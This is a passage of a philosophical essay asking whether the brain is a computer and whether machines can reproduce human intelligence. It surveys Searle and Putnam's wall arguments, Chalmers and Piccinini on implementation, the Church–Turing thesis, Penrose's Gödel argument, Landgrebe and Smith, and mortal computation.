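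A brain could compute without being programmable, as most Turing machines do. Brette doubts this weaker claim too, or at least doubts that the people who make it know what they mean by it. An algorithm consists of a finite set of elementary operations carried out in a certain order. The planets move according to laws, but their motion has no elementary operations, so those laws are a model and not an algorithm. The same is true of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes during an impulse. A computer solves these equations in small time steps that the neuron itself does not take.

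Richards and Lillicrap agree with Brette that being able to simulate something doesn't make it a computer, and give the example of a bouncing ball. Unlike them, Brette wants evidence of elementary operations in the brain before anyone says that it runs algorithms.

His test case is neuroscientists' claim that the brain computes where a sound comes from. If they only mean that people can tell where sounds come from, the word "computes" adds nothing. They may mean that the brain locates the sound through a series of small operations, which someone would have to find. Or they may mean that some brain activity represents the sound's position, and then they must explain what makes brain activity represent anything, correctly or incorrectly.

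In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the input and output, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that do this. For example, a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, so a listener can work out its direction from the delay. That explanation is at the computational level. It leaves open how the brain represents the delay, what steps turn it into a direction, and which neurons take part.

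Brette quotes Marr's view that the brain is a computer "in a sense", but that "to say this without qualification is misleading". Marr preferred to call it an information-processing device. His levels of analysis let theorists study what a brain computes without claiming that anyone could program it. They also encourage an attitude Brette complains about, that biology is mere "implementation" and theorists can leave it until last. If biological computationalism is right, they can't safely do this, because the levels can't be separated.

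### Searle's wall

Searle rejected an assumption shared by all the views so far, that there is a fact about whether a given thing computes. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he argued that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of the program. If such a match is all it takes to run a program, both the brain and the wall run programs.

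In 1988 Putnam turned a similar idea into a proof as part of his case against functionalism, which he had helped to found. He argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states). The proof can be illustrated with a wall and two simple machines. The wall warms up in the morning sun, and its exact physical states in four successive minutes are labelled w1, w2, w3 and w4. One machine alternates between states A and B. The other is a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green.

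| Minute | State of the wall | Read as the two-state machine | Read as the traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | A | green |
| 2 | w2 | B | amber |
| 3 | w3 | A | red |
| 4 | w4 | B | green |

To get the two-state machine, define A as "w1 or w3" and B as "w2 or w4". The wall then goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine's rules require. To get the traffic light, define green as "w1 or w4", amber as w2 and red as w3. The proof requires only that the wall never return to exactly the same physical state, so that there is always a new state to list. Putnam argued that open systems meet this condition because the outside world constantly affects them.

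The person who writes the list has to know what the machine would do before they can match the wall to it, so nobody could use the wall to find out anything.

Putnam's wall has no inputs or outputs, unlike a brain. For machines with inputs and outputs, he argued that anything with the right outward behaviour would implement every automaton that produces that behaviour. If Putnam was right, the internal differences that separate functionalism from behaviourism would not matter.

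### What the wall would have done

Chalmers argued in reply to Putnam in 1996 that to implement a machine, a system must follow its rules in situations that didn't arise as well as in those that did. The rule "from A, go to B" covers every occasion on which the machine is in A. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the wall would have entered a state that isn't on the list, and nothing suggests that its next state would have been the right one. Similarly, the exclusive-or network of McCulloch and Pitts has to give the right output for all four combinations of its inputs, so a wall that happens to match one row of the table has not computed anything.

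This requirement rules out ordinary walls, but Chalmers noticed that it is still too weak. Suppose the wall contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Whoever writes the list can use a different dial setting for each state the machine might have started in, and the clock guarantees that every move on the list will happen. A clock and a dial would then implement every automaton that has no inputs.

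Chalmers's solution was to require each part of the computation to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. The state of a real computer consists of the states of many components, and what each component does next depends on the others. A machine with ten on-off parts has 1,024 possible states, and the same ten physical parts must change to the correct next state from every one of them. Each additional part doubles the number of states. A laptop can meet this condition because engineers built it to, but a wall has practically no chance of meeting it by accident.

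A rock still implements some very simple computations, such as that of a machine with one state that never changes, as Chalmers accepts. This is compatible with the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind, provided that rocks don't carry out that computation.

Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought there was a deeper problem. Physics describes voltages, not ones and zeros, so somebody always has to decide that a voltage counts as a one. In his view, then, no definition can make computation a physical fact about the brain.

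### Mechanisms that compute

Piccinini's account of computation, which he set out at length in 2015, answers this objection more directly. He holds that a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate items according to a rule that does not depend on what the items are made of. The items might be voltages or the beads of an abacus, as long as the mechanism responds differently to different ones. A stomach also has a function, but it has to act on food with acids and enzymes, so digestion is not computation.

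*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) applies this to ones and zeros. The names are arbitrary, and an engineer could swap them without changing the machine. But the grouping of voltages into digits is not arbitrary, because the circuit responds in the same way to all the voltages that count as one digit. Nothing in the wall treats states w1 and w3 alike, so only the person with the list groups them together.

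Piccinini's account also reasonably implies that the thrown ball does not compute, because the ball has no function of manipulating anything. A function doesn't require a designer, since the heart's function is to pump blood although nobody designed it. Whether the brain computes then becomes an empirical question about nerve impulses. Piccinini thinks it does, because impulses matter mainly for their rate and timing, which other materials could reproduce. He does not think this makes the brain a digital computer.

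### Computation without an observer

Lerchner (2026) builds on Searle's objection, arguing that a single changing voltage could be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices, and that nothing about the voltage makes any one reading correct. On this view, computation requires a conscious "mapmaker" to turn continuous physics into symbols, so it cannot produce consciousness.

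In reply, Ma and Kanai separate three choices involved in describing a system as computing. They agree with Lerchner that the first, the choice of labels, is up to the observer. The second is where the system ends, which of its quantities to track and how to interfere with them. Scientists make this choice too, but unlike the choice of labels, it can be wrong, because it leads to predictions about what happens when they interfere. The third is the level of detail at which to describe the system. Ma and Kanai argue that the system's own responses determine this once the other matters are fixed.

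They propose two tests for whether a computational property belongs to the system itself:

- It must survive a change of names, as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the x-axis and the y-axis.
- It must come from several quantities that constrain one another, and it must show up in how the system responds when someone interferes with them.

A recording of a brain's activity fails the second test. If someone alters one moment of the recording, the rest doesn't change as the brain's activity would have. A bimetallic strip, the part of an old thermostat that bends when it warms up, passes the first test but fails the second because, at the level of detail that matters here, it has only one changing quantity.

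Ma and Kanai make a good case against the claim that any system can be said to carry out any computation, but they do not show that each system carries out exactly one. Their result depends on a prior choice of boundaries and quantities, and they admit that different ways of choosing the level of detail can give different answers. Their tests are meant for consciousness, so they are stricter than an argument about intelligence needs. A table that listed the right reply to every possible question would fail the tests because its entries don't constrain one another. The table would still be intelligent if intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as it is in Chalmers's emulation argument.

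### Which definitions matter for machine intelligence?

| What it takes to be a computer, or to compute | Verdict on the brain |
|---|---|
| Being a serial, digital machine like a laptop | Not a computer |
| Being programmable (Brette) | Not a computer, though a person who follows written instructions may be one |
| Being able in theory to compute any computable function (Richards and Lillicrap) | Literally a computer |
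| Matching a computation under some list of states (the definition that Searle and Putnam attacked) | Computes, and so does a wall |
| Having separate parts that would make the right move from every state (Chalmers) | Computes something, but scientists have to find out what |
| Being a mechanism for manipulating items by a rule that does not depend on their material (Piccinini) | Computes, if only features such as the rate and timing of impulses matter |
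| Computing as living tissue does, with no line between hardware and software (SciTechDaily) | Computes, but not as a program that one could lift out of the tissue |

The brain is not a laptop and is probably not programmable, but this does not limit what machines can do, because a machine may reach the same result in another way. Brette heard this argument from AI researchers several years ago. When Brette criticised the idea of neural codes in a 2019 article, the journal published 25 replies. According to Wang, a group from DeepMind replied that AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, did not draw on any theory of neural codes. The example showed that engineers could succeed without such a theory, but it did not support neural codes as a theory of the brain.

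Richards and Lillicrap's "yes" doesn't help the case for AGI either. If the brain can compute any computable function, then brains can in theory do whatever computers do, but the argument for AGI needs the converse, that computers can do whatever brains do. And if the brain computes only in the sense that a wall does, we can't conclude anything about its intelligence from that.

The definitions that matter for machine intelligence are Chalmers's and Piccinini's. If the brain's intelligence consists of computation in either sense, then another system that carries out the same computation would be intelligent too, whatever its material. If that computation is also an algorithm, a universal computer could run it, given enough time and memory. According to biological computationalism, reproducing the computation would be harder, because a program that left out the brain's chemistry might leave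 out part of the computation.

Showing that the brain is not a computer under these definitions would not rule out machine intelligence. A computer can work out where the planets will be even though the planets don't compute their orbits.

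## Can a computer reproduce everything that a brain does?

A computer might be able to simulate the brain even if the brain is not a computer, but this does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which is not about simulating brains. Searle thought that it obviously did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) quotes his 1992 argument that, by "Church's thesis", a digital computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps, so it "follows trivially" that one can simulate the brain. His argument needs a different claim, which is much less certain.

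### Two different theses

In the 1930s Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church tried to define exactly what a person could compute by following rules. Logicians call a method "effective" if it is an algorithm that a person could in principle carry out with only paper and pencil in a finite number of steps.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The main evidence is that Turing, Church and others defined computability in very different ways, yet their definitions cover exactly the same functions.

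The argument from brains to machines needs a claim about physical systems, because a brain is not a clerk following a list of instructions. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed such a claim in 1985. In its current form, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. If this is true, such a machine can simulate a brain. Chalmers relies on a very similar claim when he argues that a computation could simulate the brain's microphysical processes to any desired precision.

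The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks that many authors confuse one thesis with the other. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland called it a "myth" that Turing had proved a result about the limits of all machines. He found the myth in Daniel Dennett, who wrote that Turing had proven that the universal machine can compute any function that a computer "with any architecture" can, and in Paul and Patricia Churchland, who concluded that an ordinary computer with the right program, memory and time could display any systematic pattern of responses to its environment.

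Newell argued that because so many definitions of computability agree, they must capture what machines in general can do. Copeland replies that they were all definitions of what a person can do by rote, so their agreement is no evidence about machines that work in some other way.

This changes what kind of evidence the argument needs. Logic alone can't establish the physical thesis, because it is easy to describe a machine that would do more than any Turing machine. A machine that took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. It would write 0, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. After two minutes, the answer would be on the tape. Presumably nobody can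 build this machine, but the reason is physical.

Nobody knows whether nature contains anything that a Turing machine cannot simulate. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation could start in a computable state and then behave in a way that contradicts the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, but that starting state may not be physically possible. Turing's student Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic machine with discrete states, given limits on how small its parts can be and how fast signals can travel. Those limits seem reasonable for a brain, but a brain may be a continuous system, which Gandy's result does not cover.

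The argument for machine intelligence doesn't need the whole physical thesis. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates the thesis that the original arguments support from its physical relatives, and defends only a modest physical version, which covers what physical systems can compute rather than everything they do. If intelligence is a matter of computing, the modest version is enough. Even if it isn't, a wave somewhere else in the universe that no computer can reproduce would not matter. An opponent has to show, as Penrose tried to, that the brain contains a process that no computer can approximate and that intelligence depends on it.

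### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a Turing machine can list everything it proves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some program captures everything a certain mathematician can prove about arithmetic. Its results are the theorems of a formal system, F.
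2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F does not prove G.
4. But that is what G says, so G is true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So she can prove something that F cannot, and the program did not capture her abilities after all. The same goes for any other program.

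Most critics think the argument fails at step 5. Putnam had already made this objection in 1960. The reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. She may well know this about a simple textbook system, but F is meant to capture all her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and nobody has shown that the mathematician can establish it either.

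Mathematicians have been wrong about whether their axioms are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose gave a second version in 1994, which does not require the mathematician to inspect the program. Suppose she is told that she is F. She is certain that her methods lead only to truths, so she concludes that F is reliable, and that F together with the statement "I am F" is reliable too. She can now see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true, although the system cannot prove it. Yet she reached that conclusion using only the system. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that she is F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that it comes from her certainty, because any reasoner who is sure of its own reliability in this way runs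 into a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer.

The argument is also about an ideal mathematician who never makes a mistake, whereas real mathematicians guess, get things wrong and correct themselves. A machine that did mathematics this way would not be listing the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem would not limit it in the way that Lucas and Penrose need. Turing pointed out in 1950 that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one.

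### Penrose's quantum brain

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no algorithm can reproduce. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't supply one, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. He therefore proposed new physics. In quantum theory, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose suggested that gravity makes a large enough superposition collapse into a single state, and that no algorithm determines the result. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells, including neurons, keep their shape.

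A superposition can affect thought only if it lasts long enough for a neuron to use it. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would settle into one state in about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times as long as even the microtubule superposition would last.

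Hameroff and two physicists, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a model that nobody had proposed. When they redid the calculation for their own model, they found that the superposition would last between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds. They added that ions and ordered water around the microtubules might shield them and make the superposition last about a thousand times longer, which would be enough. The corrections to Tegmark's model may be fair, but the superposition is still too short-lived without the shielding, which was a conjecture.

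Even a long-lived superposition in the brain would show only that the brain uses quantum effects, which a Turing machine can simulate. Penrose's view also requires that gravity causes the collapse, that the result is uncomputable, and that neurons use it for reasoning. His main reason for believing all this is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so if that argument fails, there is little reason to accept his view.

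### Following a brain exactly

A digital computer also has to round continuous quantities, such as the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain. These can take any real value, and most real numbers can't be computed by any program, because there are more real numbers than programs. The Deutsch–Wolfram thesis therefore covers only simulation to a specified accuracy.

Rounding does little harm in many systems, but in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Suppose errors in a simulated brain doubled every tenth of a second. An error of one part in a trillion would grow as large as the quantity itself in about four seconds. Measuring the brain ten times more precisely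 would delay this by only a third of a second.

Chaos doesn't refute the physical thesis. Given an exact starting state, a computer can follow a chaotic system for any length of time by keeping enough digits. But nobody can measure a brain exactly, and heat and stray signals constantly disturb it. So in practice no simulation could follow one person's brain exactly and predict what she will say next Tuesday.

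A computer can be intelligent without reproducing the exact course that a particular brain takes. If someone had drunk another cup of coffee this morning, her brain would have taken a different course, and she would have been just as intelligent. A simulation only has to take a course that a brain like hers might have taken. Turing made this point in 1950 using the example of a machine that computes with continuous quantities and gives slightly variable answers. If asked for the value of π, it might give any of several numbers near 3.14. A digital computer could not predict which, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

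The simulated brain activity still has to be typical in the respects that matter. If rounding errors gradually turned healthy activity into something like a seizure, the simulation would have failed, so someone has to check for this.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that approximation will not do. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist from Smith's own university, lays out their argument. In outline, it is:

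1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, a system that statistical models can't capture. Averages over time or over many cases leave out information that matters, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is one of their main examples. What someone says may depend on a remark from an hour ago, and no collection of past conversations reliably represents the next one. They consider turbulence one of the simplest complex systems, and say that nobody can compute turbulent flow exactly.

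Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from "nobody knows how" to "nobody ever could". They write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", but they accept that mathematicians will discover new types. To rule out a big enough discovery, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. A logician can prove that no program is able to tell, for every program, whether it will stop, by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof of impossibility, so Rapaport concludes that they have shown a practical limit at most. He adds that a complex-systems textbook they cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

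Rapaport also rejects Landgrebe and Smith's second premise. Human abilities vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range, which does not require a perfect copy of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that a machine with an imperfect model of language might miss a pun or answer a cry for help with a routine question, but people do both too. People get by with partial models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that thinking is manageable only because these models leave most of the world out.

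Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model isn't good enough because its predictions will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to be about how hard the computation would be, and answers that some hard problems still have solvable cases. Their claim reads more naturally as a point about chaos, which would rule out following one brain exactly but not producing typical intelligent behaviour.

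The objection to the second premise is more damaging, because hoping that mathematics will advance is not evidence that it will. Computers can also get good results without an exact model. One example that Hassabis and Manyika discuss is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. An average protein could fold in about 10<sup>300</sup> ways, far too many to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and can predict a new one in seconds, usually closely enough for biologists to use. Hassabis suspects that ordinary computers can model most natural systems. AlphaFold is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's final shape and not how it moves, but it shows that a useful prediction doesn't always require simulating every step.

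Language is a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport said in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

### The storm and the calculator

A computer that simulated a brain well enough might still only describe intelligence, as a weather program describes rain without making anything wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated hurricane with a simulated calculator. The hurricane simulation keeps the mathematical relations between wind, water and heat but contains no water. A program that simulates a desktop calculator down to its logic gates also leaves out the original material, but when someone types in 2 + 2 and it displays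 4, it has really added the numbers.

A computer that simulates addition can actually add, because addition only requires the right relation between the numbers that go in and the number that comes out, and a simulation can preserve that relation. A simulated storm is not a storm because it contains no moving air or water. Rapaport similarly says that emulating a process that works on information can amount to carrying it out.

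Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the comparison doesn't settle the question for consciousness, because people disagree about whether simulated consciousness would be real, like simulated addition, or only a model, like a simulated storm. If intelligence means the ability to do intellectual work, it is like addition. A simulated mathematician can produce a real proof, which anyone can check, and a simulated translator can produce a real translation. People who think intelligence also requires understanding or consciousness will not accept this definition, and the calculator example gives them no reason to.

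Some skilled work seems to be partly computation and partly physical action. A simulated plumber can't mend a real pipe, but the simulation could work out which movements to make, and a robot could make them. A simulation may also be too slow for some tasks. If it ran a thousand times slower than a brain, it could still prove theorems, but it couldn't hold a conversation or drive a car. Neither the Church–Turing thesis nor the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis takes time into account, so neither guarantees a simulation that is fast enough to be useful.

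### Is human intelligence general?

How much a machine would have to reproduce depends on how much people can do. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember and explore enough possible moves, though robots still can't do things any cat can do. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument and Hassabis's answer.

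Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, because no learning method is best for every task. By "general" he meant that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

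LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute whatever a Turing machine can, but thought that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation about yes-or-no visual tasks, each of which assigns an answer to every pattern the eye can send to the brain. An eye with only two on-off signals could send four patterns, which allows 16 possible tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so it could send 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> patterns, and the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to *that* power. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can perform at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these tasks, a vanishingly small share.

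The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn, and no computer that anyone could build would manage them either. The calculation shows that human intelligence is not universal, which Hassabis had already granted, but not that it is narrow across the tasks people care about.

Neither position counts against machine intelligence. If people are specialists, a machine that matches them has less to reproduce. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to outdo people "at anything important that we can do" and can also do things people can't. This goal is at least as ambitious as AGI in most respects. LeCun calls predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" because he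 thinks language models can't cope with the complexity of the real world. He doesn't claim that brains do something no computer could.

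## Do the physical differences between brains and chips matter?

The Church–Turing and Deutsch–Wolfram theses don't account for time or energy, so a computer might be able to reproduce everything a brain does and still be too slow, or use too much energy, to be worth building. A physical difference between brains and chips could limit what a machine can compute, or only make it slower or less energy-efficient. It could also matter to consciousness without affecting what the machine can do.

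In the table below, the figures for neurons, connections, firing rate and power come from the philosopher Paul Thagard's *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) quotes the figure for the computing cluster. The figure for the brain's precision is von Neumann's estimate, and the rest are standard figures.

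| | Brain | Digital hardware | What the difference limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | About 86 billion neurons | 80 billion transistors on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 | Nothing by itself, because the units do different jobs |
| Connections | About 10,000 for each neuron | A few for each transistor | Speed and cost |
| Activity | About 100 impulses a second for an active neuron | Trillions of operations a second for a chip | Speed |
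| Signals | Up to about 100 metres a second | A large fraction of the speed of light | Speed |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 2 million watts for a large computing cluster | Cost |
| Precision | Two or three decimal digits | From about two digits to sixteen, as the programmer chooses | Little, since a computer can work at either level |
| Memory | In the same connections that process signals | Mostly apart from the circuits that do arithmetic | Speed and cost |

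None of these differences limits what a digital computer can compute with enough time and memory. A brain's billions of neurons work at once, but a computer can simulate them by updating one at a time and storing each result until all are updated. This may take far too long, depending on how much arithmetic is needed to simulate a second of brain activity, and estimates of that differ enormously.

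Von Neumann thought the brain's low precision showed that it used an unfamiliar kind of mathematics. Engineers have since found that artificial neural networks also work well at low precision. Many AI chips can use 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits of precision. Programs can also simulate the brain's noise by adding random numbers where needed.

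An ordinary computer uses extra time and energy because its memory is separate from its arithmetic unit. Before it can multiply a signal by the strength of a connection, it has to fetch that strength from memory, and engineers call the resulting delay the von Neumann bottleneck. A synapse stores the strength and applies it in the same place. But the separation doesn't put any computation out of reach, since a universal Turing machine also keeps its data on a tape, apart from the head that works on it, and it can run any algorithm.

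The cluster draws roughly 100,000 times as much power as a brain. AI data centres can draw hundreds of megawatts, so the ratio for them is even larger. But a data centre may serve millions of people at once or train a model that other machines will then run, so its power use isn't directly comparable to that of a single brain.

### Why a neuron is not a transistor

An H100 chip has nearly as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but the comparison is not very informative because transistors and neurons work so differently. A transistor in a digital chip is a switch, and the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A neuron receives signals at thousands of synapses, most of them on its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect its input. The effect of each signal depends on where it arrives and on what arrived nearby just before. Many synapses have NMDA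 receptors, proteins that pass much current only if a chemical signal arrives while the local voltage is already raised. Several signals close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same signals spread over the whole cell.

Beniaguev, Segev and London measured this complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to copy one neuron (*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, 2023; first published in 2021). They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. They fed it random input patterns and trained networks to predict when it would fire, to the nearest millisecond. A good copy needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

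*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applied the same method to human neurons and found them harder to copy. Networks with 128 units in each layer predicted the firing of a human cell less accurately than that of a rat cell, at every depth tested. The human cell has larger and more branched dendrites, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. At 128 units per layer, a network of five to eight layers uses 640 to 1,024 artificial units to model one neuron.

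These networks copied models of neurons, not living cells, and a different type of network might need fewer layers. They also had to predict individual impulses to the millisecond, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on such detail. Still, the results show how much the neurons of McCulloch and Pitts leave out. They also show that a digital network can copy the electrical behaviour of a realistic model neuron, so the complexity of neurons means a brain simulation would need more computing power, but doesn't make one impossible.

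Neurons work chemically as well as electrically. At most synapses, an electrical impulse releases molecules that bind to receptors on the next cell, and Chirimuuta points out that much of the brain's signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. The brain uses impulses, which take more energy, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. Chemical processes also control how connections change during learning. Biologists can simulate these reactions on computers, but Chirimuuta argues that simulating the whole circuit behind even one mental task would take too much computing.

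Neurons also keep growing. Their dendrites put out tiny spines towards passing fibres, where new synapses can form, and other synapses disappear. A chip's wiring doesn't change after manufacture, but a program can keep a list of which simulated neurons are connected and add or delete entries. Growth, like chemistry, therefore increases the computation a simulation needs without making the simulation impossible.

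### Mortal computation

Engineers could make some computers use less energy by giving up the ability to copy software from one machine to another. In 2022 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning whose results are useful only on the hardware that produced them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes him as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

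Suppose an analog chip has to multiply a signal by 0.6, but a slightly faulty component passes only 90 per cent of the current it should. The chip learns by adjusting its settings until its answers are right, so it settles on 0.667, because 0.667 × 0.9 is about 0.6. On a second chip, the same component passes 110 per cent of the current. If someone copies the setting across, the second chip multiplies by 0.73 instead of 0.6. With millions of components, each slightly different, the copied settings would be useless.

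Engineers design digital hardware to treat every voltage within a certain range as the same digit, so small faults don't matter. A program or a trained network can then run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls the knowledge in such a program or network immortal because it survives the loss of any particular machine.

In his public lectures, Hinton has emphasised another advantage, which is that copies of a network can share what they learn. A thousand copies can each train on different text. Because their connections correspond one to one, they can average the changes each has made, and every copy then benefits from all the text. People can't do this, since no two brains have the same wiring. A teacher can only talk and demonstrate, and the student's brain has to find its own way to produce the right answers.

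Running networks that can be copied from chip to chip takes more energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware can be much more efficient if it uses its own physics to compute, but that each network is then tied to the small manufacturing differences of its own chip. *Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further and defines a mortal computer as one whose software has no meaning without the hardware that runs it. The setting of 0.667 is useless to someone who knows nothing about the first chip, but someone who measured the faulty component could simulate it and the setting together on a digital computer. In that case, mortality makes it harder to copy what a chip has learned, but it doesn't limit what a digital computer can work out.

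Kleiner thinks that mortal computation may matter for consciousness. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that computational functionalism is true, so that feeling pain consists in carrying out a certain computation.
2. A program is a combination of basic instructions, so anything that carries out the program's computation must be able to carry out those instructions.
3. Some animals feel pain but can't carry out such instructions.
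4. So the computation that pain consists in is not a program.

Any Turing machine's computation can be written as a program, so Kleiner concludes that pain must be a mortal computation. The second premise needs care because the exclusive-or network of McCulloch and Pitts can't follow a list of instructions, yet it gives the same outputs as a program for exclusive-or. Kleiner answers that two systems can produce the same outputs by different computations, and that only one of the computations might be conscious. This position is coherent, but it means that his argument doesn't apply to intelligence as Chalmers measures it, for which the same outputs are enough. Kleiner also accepts that a digital computer might carry out a mortal computation, so he doesn't claim to have proved that AI can't be conscious.

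### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard argues that philosophers have neglected energy because they think about Turing machines, which don't need a power supply. His target is substrate independence, which he defines as the claim that mind and computation do not depend on any particular kind of physical implementation. In outline, he argues:

1. How a real system processes information depends on its energy supply.
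2. How it gets and uses energy depends on what it is made of.
3. So how it processes information depends on what it is made of.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because A may depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. A larger problem is that a computation can depend on its material in this sense and still be carried out in many different materials. An abacus and a phone use very different amounts of energy, from different sources, but both can add 17 and 25. The material affects how fast they do it and how much energy they use.

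His better argument is about what he calls tipping points, where a change in the amount of energy available changes what a system can do. Neurons need a lot of energy, and the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply while making up only 2 per cent of its weight. He cites a theory that cooking made food easier to digest about 1.5 million years ago, which let our ancestors feed larger brains and eventually made language and art possible. Energy can also limit how fast a brain works, which matters when an animal has to recognise a predator in time to escape.

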